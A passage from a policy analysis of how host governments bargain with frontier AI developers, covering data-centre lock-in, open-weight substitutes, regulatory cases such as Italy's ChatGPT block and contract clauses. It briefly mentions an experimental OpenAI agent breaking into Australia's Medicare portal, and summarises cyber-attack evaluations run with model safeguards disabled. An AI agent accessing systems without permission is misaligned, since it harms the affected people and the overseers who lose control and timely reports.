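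*World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, told a conference in May, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." In the terms of the worked example, he was publicly giving up his country's outside option. The deal's value to the UAE depended on American trust, and a visible Chinese alternative might have lost it the chips, so giving up the option may have been sensible even though it appears to weaken the UAE's position.

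A comparison with Saudi Arabia gives that strategy some support. The US had approved chips for both G42 and the Saudi company Humain, up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. Since then the UAE has received a standing legal status, while Saudi Arabia still depends on a licence that the US can revoke for a particular product or user. Park attributes the difference mainly to the UAE's closer defence ties and its cooperation on export controls. She does not think links with China clearly distinguish the two countries, since both have some.

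### Does power shift once the site exists?

In the 1970s, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". A mining company can choose among several countries before it digs, so each offers it low taxes. Once the company has paid for the mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise the tax. On this theory, host governments should gain bargaining power as companies build data centres.

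Abu Dhabi provides some evidence for this. The first 200 megawatts are almost finished, and work continued after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial y centros de datos en el Golfo Pérsico?*. OpenAI could not easily move a building and its grid connection to another country. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the big American cloud companies and the Gulf.

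But a data centre differs from a mine in ways that favour the developer. Its most valuable parts are the chips, which lose value quickly as faster ones appear. A government that seized a copper mine could sell copper for decades, but the hardware in a seized data centre would be ageing within a few years, and the government would need the US government's permission to replace it.

The theory also assumes that the foreign company paid for the asset. To the extent that G42 and the Emirati state paid for the site, the host has sunk its own money. At full capacity, the planned campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. If the UAE builds power stations for the campus, that money will be sunk too, and the UAE will need a customer for the electricity. The American government can also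 reach the UAE's matching investments in the US.

Six months after wartime attacks on its data centres in the UAE, Amazon said it could not restore access to data held only in one of its zones there. Jesse Marks, who runs an advisory firm, told EnterpriseAM that a global cloud company can usually move work to a data centre in another country, while a state running its own systems often has nowhere to move it.

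Meanwhile the host's staff and systems adapt to the developer's product. This lock-in builds up in schools and ministries, and it can happen in heavy industry too. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Emirati state oil company, ADNOC, agreed to use an OpenAI platform to coordinate production planning, transport and sales. ADNOC expects to prepare plans in hours instead of months. If that works, it will find it hard to return to its old methods. Its own system, ENERGYai, which draws on more than 50 years of company data, is a partial alternative, but someone would have to keep it good enough to take over.

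The worked example can show both effects. If building a site reduces the developer's outside option from 30 to 10, the host no longer has to concede anything. If staff habits then reduce the host's outside option from 70 to 50, the host concedes 10, as it did at the start. Vernon's theory correctly predicts the direction of the first change, but he was writing about industries in which the second change mattered less.

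A government has the least bargaining power over a developer that serves its country remotely. Anthropic could sell to the whole Australian public service without owning a building there, and Australia's dependence would grow while Anthropic's did not. A host that wants leverage from a data centre should therefore get the developer's promises on testing and continuity before it commits public money, and make later permits or power connections conditional on the developer keeping them.

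### The home state's hold on both sides

Vernon considered a company and a host. Farrell and Newman's (2019) theory explains why the company's own government may have more power than either. *Weaponized interdependence* argues that global networks concentrate traffic in a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it against other states. That state can watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or deny others access to it (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment messages. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from a position in a network.

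Farrell and Newman argue that the state needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. The US has jurisdiction over OpenAI and Anthropic, but its institutions' powers are less clear because lawyers still dispute whether export law covers remote use of a model. The dispute has hardly mattered in practice, because developers complied with the June 2026 directive and with later informal requests. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the directive as the closing of a chokepoint.

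The panopticon effect is harder to demonstrate. American courts can order providers to hand over some data, and US agencies see many new models early. But there is no public evidence that the US government systematically watches how foreign governments use Claude or ChatGPT.

Woodward and Rogoyski also predict from this literature that states which suffer coercion will look for ways to escape it. Their best precedent is satellite navigation. The US deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the US.

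Six months after the directive, there was little evidence of a similar exit from American AI. ENISA was still seeking access to the model it had lost, and the UAE had deepened its commitment. This may be because leaving is harder than it was with GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country that caught up would have to spend much more each year to keep up. Six months is also a short time to judge by, since Galileo took many years to build.

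Since a contract with the developer cannot bind its home state, a host should not concede much for a promise of uninterrupted service.

### What an open-weight substitute is worth

For most host governments, the cheapest way to improve their alternative to a deal is to run an open-weight model. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The UK institute compared two open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks and found them about half a year behind.

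A newer Chinese model gives a similar result. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The leading American models averaged 28.5. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February, averaged 16 steps in the British institute's April test of what appears to be the same simulation. If the testers gave both models similar budgets, Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind closed models on this test. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the best closed models did so six or seven times.

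Measuring the lag in months can obscure a large difference in what the models can do. The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have seen that performance, though a vetted cyber-defence agency might.

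The value of the substitute therefore depends on the task. Suppose a health ministry wants summaries of case notes, and an open-weight model is worth 90 to it, compared with 100 for the closed one. In the worked example, the ministry would concede nothing. If the same open-weight model is worth only 40 to a cyber-defence agency, the agency would concede 25. A government that negotiates one deal for both should avoid conceding more for the ministry's access because the agency's need is urgent.

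These values have to include the cost of running the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A host that has downloaded the weights but has nowhere to run them cannot credibly threaten to switch.

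Politics can also make open-weight models a weaker substitute. In July 2026 there were reports that the US was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The two companies may be right about the dangers, but they would also gain if governments had fewer alternatives to their products. China could also restrict future releases. Woodward and Rogoyski advise hosts to keep their own copies of the weights and to practise switching, but a stored copy will fall further behind newer models each month.

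For some hosts, such as the UAE, using a Chinese model could also jeopardise what they want from the US, so the drawbacks may go beyond the price of the hardware.

### Do governments get better terms together?

Governments that negotiate as a group gain bargaining power only if doing so changes either side's outside option. They could build a shared fallback that no member could afford alone, or leave the developer with fewer other customers. If ten hosts like the one in the worked example bargain together and no outside option changes, the gains on both sides are ten times as large, but each host still concedes 10. If shared computers raised each host's outside option from 70 to 80, each would concede 5.

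The EU has gone furthest in acting as a bloc. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a developer cannot get an exemption by offering one member state a data centre. The EU also plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. However, one American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000, and Europe will have to import its chips. Member states mostly make purchases separately, and Estonia, Greece and Ireland each have their own partnership with OpenAI. ENISA did not get Mythos quickly despite the EU's market of 450 million people, partly because the US government had its own reasons to refuse.

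Under a May 2026 MOU, the Australian and British AI safety institutes aim to share information on new capabilities, exchange testing methods and do joint research, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The published overview does not mention joint negotiations with developers, but Australia would bargain better if Britain told it what access developers have granted and which requests they have refused. Confidentiality terms may prevent Britain from sharing some of this information.

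The "trusted partners" scheme discussed by the G7, a group of large advanced economies, would pool demand for access to restricted models. Chatham House warns that this would increase fears of a gap between members and non-members. The scheme could also weaken a wider coalition, because the countries with the most influence in Washington would have less reason to argue for everyone else.

Proposals for "middle powers" try to include more of those countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation still gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. Chatham House wants such countries to cooperate on building AI with limited resources and on preparing for shared crises. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that coalitions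 seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies.

The main obstacle is that each member can gain by leaving the group. Suppose two hosts agree to reject a developer's terms until it offers both of them proper testing. If both keep to the agreement, each ends up with 95. If one accepts the terms in return for early access, it gets 97 and the other gets 80. If both accept, each gets 90. Each host does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 90 instead of 95.

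Some governments have already acted separately. British officials lobbied Washington and reportedly regained their own access to new models, but no public exemption for other countries followed. Once Britain had access, it had less reason to press for a general rule. The Gulf states have also built separately, and the US has given the UAE better terms than Saudi Arabia.

A coalition is more likely to hold if it asks for things its members do not compete over. Early access is worth more to a country when its neighbours lack it, while a published rule on cut-offs is just as useful to a country when others have it too. Members could also agree to share what they learn from any early access. If that reduced the reward for breaking ranks from 97 to 94, each host would prefer to hold out, provided it trusted the other to do the same. A developer could try to prevent this sharing by making early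 access conditional on secrecy, so members would have to agree in advance to refuse that condition.

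## When can a host state refuse or limit a developer's terms?

A host state can nearly always decline a new deal, because it only has to carry on as before. It can attach limits if the developer wants the deal enough to accept them. Restricting a service that people already use is harder, because the state needs legal authority and the users need an alternative. Italy and South Korea each restricted a foreign chatbot and got better privacy terms within three months. But neither country depended on the chatbot to run its hospitals or ministries, so their success is weak evidence that a more dependent state could do the same.

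### What each choice requires

Suppose a developer wants to keep the health ministry's case notes for a year to investigate misuse. If the ministry has not signed anything, it can refuse and lose only the benefits of the model. If it is still negotiating, it can ask for an exception for patient records. Its chances depend on whether a rival developer offers such an exception and how much the developer wants the contract.

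If nurses already use the model every day, the ministry must meet four conditions before it can stop them. It needs legal authority over the hospitals or the developer. It needs a substitute that does the work well enough, which for case notes could be an open-weight model. It must be able to afford the retraining and retesting that a switch involves. And it must withstand pressure from the developer's home government, which may treat the decision as an attack on one of its companies. Meeting these conditions also helps a ministry that never switches, because it can negotiate with an alternative to the developer's model available.

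### Australia's refusal on copyright

Australia refused developers' request to train models on copyrighted work without permission. In July 2025 Scott Farquhar, who co-founded the software company Atlassian and leads the Tech Council, called for a legal right to do so. OpenAI and Google had also asked for exemptions, according to iTnews' *Government rules out AI training exemption in copyright laws*. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economics, proposed an exception for "text and data mining", according to Complete Music Update's *Australian government blocks potential AI copyright exception* (2025). The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out on 26 October. In *ABC Radio Interview*, she defended the time this took by saying the government had spent about three months consulting both industries.

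The refusal was easy to carry out because Parliament did not have to pass anything and no Australian lost a service. It also did not end negotiations with developers, as Anthropic signed its MOU with Australia five months later. The refusal may have kept companies from bringing training projects to the country, but that effect is harder to measure.

Australia kept its existing law but did not secure any payment for its writers and musicians. *Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025) describes three options the government went on to consider: a licence set by statute, one run by a collecting society, and voluntary deals. Rowland gave no timetable. In November 2026 the Czech broadcaster ČT24 was still describing a system in which developers have to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders. Copyright law is also largely territorial, so a developer that trains its model in California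 is mostly subject to American copyright law, even if the training data includes Australian novels.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy restricted a service that was already in use. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder (2023) reported.

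The Garante's statement of 12 April 2023 listed what OpenAI had to do to resume service in Italy. By the end of April, it had to explain to users how it handled their data and ask new users to declare that they were adults. It had to change its legal basis for training on users' data from its contract with them to either their consent or its own "legitimate interest". It also had to let people who had never used ChatGPT object to such use of their data and get false statements about themselves corrected or deleted. Two demands had later deadlines: an advertising campaign by 15 May to tell Italians about the use of their data, and a working age-verification system by 30 September.

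ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). OpenAI had met enough of the Garante's demands to satisfy it, though the age-verification system and the campaign were still outstanding. OpenAI let users throughout Europe opt out of having their conversations used for training (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*), so Italy's restriction also improved the terms for neighbouring countries.

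The Garante had much less success after it lifted the block. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for several alleged breaches, including failure to run the campaign, and ordered a new six-month one. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It ruled that the Garante had lost the authority to decide the case, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken data protection law.

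EU data protection law gives a company that operates across several member states one lead regulator, in the country where it has its main European establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. It set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's regulator recognised that company as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024. Italy's regulator, the Garante, argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before then. The court disagreed, citing a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a regulator must hand over any case it has not finally decided. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, notes that other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

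In 2023 Italy met all four conditions. It had legal authority, and the service was only four months old, so few workplaces relied on it. There was no public sign of pressure from Washington. Italy's authority is narrower now because a company with an Irish establishment deals mainly with the Irish regulator. EU law still lets other national regulators take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months. That would be long enough to repeat the 2023 block, but a longer restriction would need support from other European authorities.

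### South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became available in South Korea in mid-January 2025. On 31 January the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, asked the company how it handled users' data. The commission soon confirmed several problems and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed them. DeepSeek agreed and stopped new downloads on 15 February. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025) reports that people who already had the app could still use it, and that anyone could still use the chatbot through a web browser. The commission only advised them not to enter personal information.

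The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the US without consent. Volcano, one of the Chinese companies and an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, received the text of users' prompts. The commission estimated that this affected about 1.5 million users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The figure is probably too high, because it equals the app's 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, so someone who used the app every day would be counted 30 times.

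The commission formally recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts that Volcano held, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would count as an official order, and it would have to report on its compliance within 60 days. If it declined, the commission could open a formal investigation (Lee, 2025, *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*). This design is useful for a regulator dealing with a foreign company because the company's acceptance makes the terms binding, so the regulator does not first have to win a dispute over its authority.

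Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped. By then DeepSeek had stopped sending prompts to Volcano, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of having their data used for training. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) reports that the company formally accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. An official told the newspaper that the commission had not yet verified whether DeepSeek had deleted the old prompts.

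The commission had let DeepSeek decide when to return, as Asia Business Daily had reported a few days earlier. In both countries the service came back before the regulator had everything it wanted, and in Italy DeepSeek never provided some of what was missing. A regulator should therefore confirm that the developer has met its most important demands before lifting a restriction, because the developer has much less reason to hurry afterwards.

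### Bans on government devices

Because a government employs its staff, it can restrict what they use far more easily than what the public uses. On 4 February 2025 the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and block access to them. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, she had found an "unacceptable level of security risk". Federal bodies have to obey such directions under the government's security policy, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, so she did not need a new law.

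Australia banned DeepSeek without first asking it for changes or offering a way to have the ban lifted. The South Australian Government (2025), which issued its own ban, worried that a foreign government could give the company "extrajudicial directions" about its data. That risk comes from Chinese law and politics, so DeepSeek could not remove it by changing its privacy policy. The bans also caused little disruption. The Western Australian Government (WA Government, 2025) told its agencies that the ban did not cover other AI products, so staff could switch to a rival at once. It gave agencies until 19 February to report that they had complied.

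In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The ban also applies to federal contractors and covers products that other companies built with DeepSeek's models, according to ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. Agencies had to remove the products immediately but had 60 days to request exceptions. The Department of War and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are exempt, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026).

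The main argument for the ban is weaker when an agency runs an open-weight model on its own servers, because the prompts do not go to China. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other flaws, but the research ITPro cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the weights. A host with no frontier developer of its own should think carefully before copying the broader American ban, since it might give up its best substitute for an American model.

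China, DeepSeek's home state, objected to the US ban. Yeni Şafak's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian networks over security risks* reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the US of overstretching the idea of national security and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests. She did not announce any retaliation, though a smaller country that sold much of its output to China might have had more reason to fear it.

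| Case | What the state demanded | What it obtained | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, copyright | That developers get permission to train on Australian works | The law stayed as it was; no payment scheme yet | About three months to refuse |
| Italy, ChatGPT | Clearer notices, a proper legal basis, rights to object, age checks and a publicity campaign | Most of the privacy changes; a court later annulled the fine | 29 days to ChatGPT's return; almost three years to the judgment |
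| South Korea, DeepSeek | An end to improper transfers, deletion of old prompts and a local representative | New privacy terms and an opt-out; deletion unverified when downloads resumed | 72 days |
| Australia, government devices | Nothing from DeepSeek | An order to remove it from federal systems | Immediate |
| US, civilian agencies | Nothing from DeepSeek | An order to remove it and products built on it | Immediate, with 60 days to request exceptions |

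### What trade law allows

A state that restricts a foreign service may also break its commitments at the World Trade Organization. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services that companies supply across borders. Each member listed the sectors it would open, and many listed computer services. In the sectors it listed, a member that made no reservations may not cap the number of suppliers or treat foreign suppliers worse than its own. Members also generally have to treat suppliers from different member countries alike, even in sectors they did not list. If South Korea had suspended DeepSeek and ignored an American app that did the same things, China could have complained.

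In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body found that a complete ban on a service can count as a cap of zero, in a case Antigua and Barbuda brought over American laws against online gambling. No WTO panel is known to have ruled on an AI model, and it is debatable whether a chatbot belongs among the computer services that members listed in their commitments in the 1990s.

The cases above are fairly safe from challenge. Australia's copyright rule applies to Australian and foreign developers alike. The GATS exempts most government purchasing from its rules on market access and equal treatment, which protects bans on official devices. The American ban's effect on contractors is easier to challenge. Italy and South Korea could rely on Article XIV, which permits measures necessary to protect public order, human health or the privacy of personal data, among other aims.

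The "necessary" test is demanding because a panel would ask whether the state could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure. Article XIV also forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries and disguised protection of local companies. South Korea could point out that it had inspected six major AI services in 2024, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and that it had not cut off existing DeepSeek users. A permanent public ban on one country's models, without evidence of a specific breach, would be harder to defend.

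Article XIV bis lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as supplying armed forces or an emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel interpreted the same words in the agreement on goods in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It ruled that a state has wide discretion over what its security requires, but that a panel can check whether an emergency exists. The US rejects this reading and holds that each state alone decides whether the exception applies. Under the panel's test, a ban during an armed conflict would probably be allowed, but measures based on a general worry about dependence on foreign AI probably would not.

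These rules take years to enforce. The WTO's Appellate Body has no judges and has not been able to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing state can often block a ruling by appealing it. Even after Antigua won its case, the US did not open its gambling market. For most host states, the more immediate risk is that the developer's home government will retaliate on its own.

### Tariff threats

Canada gave way to such a threat in June 2025. Its new digital services tax took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the first payments were due by 30 June. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. The concession brought little lasting benefit. On 1 August the US raised its tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the two countries' trade agreement from 25% to 35%.

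The European Union kept enforcing its rules against American technology companies in a similar dispute. On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and to restrict their access to American chips. Eleven days later the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising. Trump threatened to respond under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs on countries whose practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The Commission did not withdraw the fine, and in December it fined the social network X €120 million.

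Canada was much more exposed than the EU because it sells about three-quarters of its goods exports to the US, compared with about a fifth of the EU's exports outside the bloc. Ottawa could also drop a tax that it had not started to collect, whereas the Commission would have had to abandon a decision it had just made under long-standing competition law. A host that expects a threat can protect its terms better with a law that officials already enforce on all companies than with a minister's recent announcement, because the law is harder to trade away.

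In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The US can still impose tariffs under Section 301, but only after an investigation, which gives the other country some warning.

Neither dispute was about access to AI models, so they are only indirect evidence of how Washington would react if an ally restricted Claude or ChatGPT. The threat about chips may be the most relevant part, because a host that is building data centres could lose more from a halt in chip deliveries than from a tariff.

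### Limits to write into a contract

Most hosts will want the service and will try to improve its terms. The health ministry could start by refusing exclusivity, which can also result from less obvious terms, such as a large minimum payment or a discount for moving all staff to one product. The ministry should keep enough of its budget free to pay for a second supplier. It should also forbid the developer to train any model on its data, as Estonia did with OpenAI and Google, and define "training" in the same clause.

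**Notice before a model changes** matters because a new version can be better on average but worse at a particular job. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many users complained, and within days it restored the old model for paying users. A ministry could require 90 days' notice, with both versions available throughout. It could then test the new version on 500 old case notes that already have correct summaries, and delay the change if the new version's summaries contain more invented drug doses than the old version's.

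Notice of suspension is less dependable. The developer can promise 90 days' notice if it ends the service for commercial reasons, but if a government orders it to stop at once, it can promise only to tell the ministry as soon as the law allows. The contract can still let the ministry stop paying during the suspension and require the developer to refund advance payments and help the ministry move to another supplier.

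OpenAI reported the Medicare breach in a late email to a tip-off inbox, so the ministry's clause on **incident reporting** should set a deadline in hours and name an office that answers at night. The agent in that case was an internal experiment, so a duty to report faults in "the service" would not have covered it. A better clause would cover any of the developer's systems that accesses the ministry's computers or data without permission.

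When the contract ends, the ministry should be able to take its files, saved instructions, conversation records and test results in a format that another product can read. The EU's Data Act already requires many cloud providers to help customers switch, normally within 30 days after a notice period of no more than two months. A developer that has fine-tuned a closed model for the ministry will not usually hand over the altered weights, so the ministry should keep the training examples to adapt another model.

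None of this helps much unless the ministry has a replacement that its own staff have used under realistic conditions. Once a year, 200 nurses could spend a day working with an open-weight model on the ministry's servers. At £20 an hour for eight hours, this would cost £32,000 in staff time even if the nurses did no other work. The exercise would reveal problems that a written plan would not, such as a missing password or a form that the replacement model misreads.

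### What Microsoft's pledge can secure

On 30 April 2025, Microsoft published a pledge to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. RUSI quotes the pledge as covering orders from "any government anywhere in the world". Microsoft planned to write the promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep copies of its code in Switzerland and let European partners use them if it lost in court.

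Once Microsoft's promise to challenge American orders is in a contract, the company must sue. That has some value, because a customer in Brussels might find it hard to challenge an order on its own, and a court can suspend an order while it hears the case. The promise also makes Microsoft less likely to comply in secret, and officials in Washington know in advance that a large American company would oppose them. If Microsoft failed to sue, a customer could claim damages for breach of contract.

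The promise cannot guarantee the service, because Microsoft would have to obey a valid order until a judge suspended it, and American judges often defer to the government on national security. Developers sometimes sue their own government. Anthropic did so in its dispute with the US defence department, as RUSI mentions, but it obeyed the June 2026 directive at once.

The wording also leaves room for smaller interruptions, because a pledge about "cloud operations in Europe" does not clearly protect one official or ministry that the US government has singled out. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself, which could be true even if Khan lost his account.

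The copies in Switzerland are a more practical safeguard, at least for ordinary software, because a partner could try to keep a document system running from its code. To run a frontier model, the partner would also need the weights and many chips, and a developer would be very reluctant to deposit the weights, its most valuable secret, abroad. A host could instead ask for an older model's weights, held by a trustee who would release them only if the service stopped for more than, say, 30 days. The home state could still forbid the release, so the ministry would do better to ask for the deposit in a country where the ministry's own courts can enforce it, and to have its open-weight replacement running in the meantime.

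## How do these arrangements compare with defence and security agreements?

Defence agreements are usually more binding and more precise than AI agreements, but they do not generally favour the dependent side. When the United States sells weapons, for example, it inspects the buyer. A country that hosts foreign troops can bargain harder because it controls the land they need. The best precedent for a host auditing a foreign supplier is a centre in Oxfordshire that examined the source code of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The centre found serious problems year after year, but Britain eventually excluded Huawei from its 5G networks mainly for other reasons.

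### Arms sales: the supplier inspects the buyer

A government that buys weapons from the US government signs a Letter of Offer and Acceptance, an agreement between the two states. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency runs these sales for the Pentagon. According to *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring* of its manual, the buyer may use the weapons only for their intended purpose and needs written American consent to pass them on. The buyer must also protect them about as well as the US would and let American officials observe how it uses them.

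The agency's inspection programme, Golden Sentry, has two levels. For most equipment, staff attached to the US embassy make checks at least once a quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. For the most sensitive items, American inspectors certify the storage site before delivery, and embassy staff then check every item by serial number each year. DSCA's memo *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (May 2026) reserves this second level for equipment whose loss would expose important American technology or encryption, or that terrorists could easily carry off. Teams from Washington also visit, usually with about two months' formal notice, and grade the buyer from "Outstanding" to "Unsatisfactory".

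A buyer that substantially breaks the terms can lose the right to further deliveries if the president or Congress so decides, but this rarely happens. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations in February 2025. The State Department had reported three to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had assessed whether most of the others needed reporting. Many may have been minor, but a supplier that wants to keep an ally also has reasons not to investigate closely.

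The inspections are also limited in scope. Pentagon officials told GAO, for its *Northern Triangle* report, that Golden Sentry checks whether the recipient still has the equipment and keeps it secure, but not how the recipient uses it.

The developer of a closed AI model has almost the opposite problem, because it can see what customers ask the model to do but may not know who or where they are. It can therefore monitor a health ministry's use remotely, and more closely than an American officer can monitor an army's.

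Arms sales are a poor model for a host that wants to audit its supplier, because in those deals the supplier has the right to inspect the buyer. But they do suggest the terms a host should expect if it wants a restricted model: a list of named users, a secure room that the supplier has approved, and a ban on sharing. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate something similar to get Mythos. A host that accepts such terms can fairly ask for some in return, such as a record of which version of the model it is using and a right to question the supplier when something goes wrong.

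### Military training

Armies that buy complicated weapons usually buy training with them. The US also pays for some foreign officers to study, mostly at American military schools, through its International Military Education and Training programme. The State Department chooses the countries and the Pentagon runs the courses. American law bars training for units credibly accused of gross human rights abuses, and the limits on the use and transfer of weapons apply to the training too.

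The US benefits from training foreign officers much as an AI developer benefits from offering free courses. An officer who has learned on American equipment may prefer it later, and will have contacts in Washington. The host country gets skills it might not have been able to afford.

An air force knows what it needs from a course because an untrained pilot cannot fly the aircraft. It can therefore specify how many pilots the supplier must train and to what standard. It can also pay for courses that teach its own mechanics to maintain the aircraft, which makes it a little less dependent on the supplier. The skills clauses in AI agreements rarely specify any standard, and the training covers how to use a product that only the developer can repair. A health ministry could set a similar standard by paying for a course only when, say, 500 nurses have passed a test on spotting drug doses invented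 by the AI.

### Bases and status-of-forces agreements

A country that hosts foreign troops usually has two kinds of agreement with the state that sends them. A basing agreement specifies which sites the troops may use, for how long and on what terms. A status-of-forces agreement specifies which law applies to them.

The best-known example of the second kind is the agreement that NATO's members signed in 1951. Its Article VII divides criminal jurisdiction by the type of offence. If an American airman in Britain injures a cyclist while driving off duty, Britain has the first right to try him, but if he was driving on duty, the US has that right. The US also has it if the only victim is another member of its force. Either state can waive its first right, and must consider a request to do so sympathetically.

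Two less well-known provisions are more useful for AI. Article VII also requires both states to help each other investigate offences and collect evidence. Under Article VIII, a cyclist hurt by a visiting airman on duty can claim from the host government under local law, without having to sue a foreign government. If the sending state alone is responsible, it repays the host 75% of the compensation.

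When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, Australia had no such arrangement with the US. In principle it had jurisdiction anyway, because OpenAI is a private company with no immunity from Australian law, but the evidence and most of the company's assets were in America. So an agreement between the two governments to hand over an agent's logs and settle victims' claims locally would be more useful to Australia than a detailed division of jurisdiction. The US would have to sign it, and would probably want the same from Australian companies.

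### The Philippines' refusal in 1991

Hosts can also refuse. The US had used bases in the Philippines since the colonial period, and a 1947 agreement let it stay for 99 years. The two governments later shortened the term to end in 1991. The 1987 Philippine constitution then allowed foreign bases to remain after that only under a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate's members.

In 1991 the US and Philippine governments agreed a treaty that would have kept the naval base at Subic Bay open for ten more years. The US offered about $203 million a year. It had already decided to give up Clark Air Base, which the eruption of Mount Pinatubo had buried in ash that June. President Corazon Aquino supported the treaty, but the Philippine Senate rejected it by 12 votes to 11 on 16 September. The last American forces left Subic in November 1992.

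The expiry date greatly helped opponents of the bases. If the old agreement had continued until someone ended it, they would have needed a majority to act. Because it lapsed, supporters needed 16 votes to keep it, and they had 11. A host that wants a real chance to reconsider an AI agreement could set a fixed end date and require a vote in parliament before renewal. None of the British and Australian MOUs with developers requires such a vote, and only one has an end date.

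By refusing, the Philippines lost American aid, some protection and a base that had employed tens of thousands of Filipinos. In 1995 China occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims. American forces later returned under a visiting forces agreement of 1998 and an access agreement of 2014, on very different terms from those of 1947. The Philippines owns the sites and any permanent buildings the Americans build there. Its officials have a right to enter every part of each site, subject to safety and security procedures. The US pays no rent. After the first ten years, either side can leave with a year's notice.

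The end of the Cold War and China's growing assertiveness explain part of this, but the 1991 vote also showed American negotiators that the Philippines could manage without the bases. Few governments have shown that they could manage without a frontier AI model.

### Britain and the F-35's software

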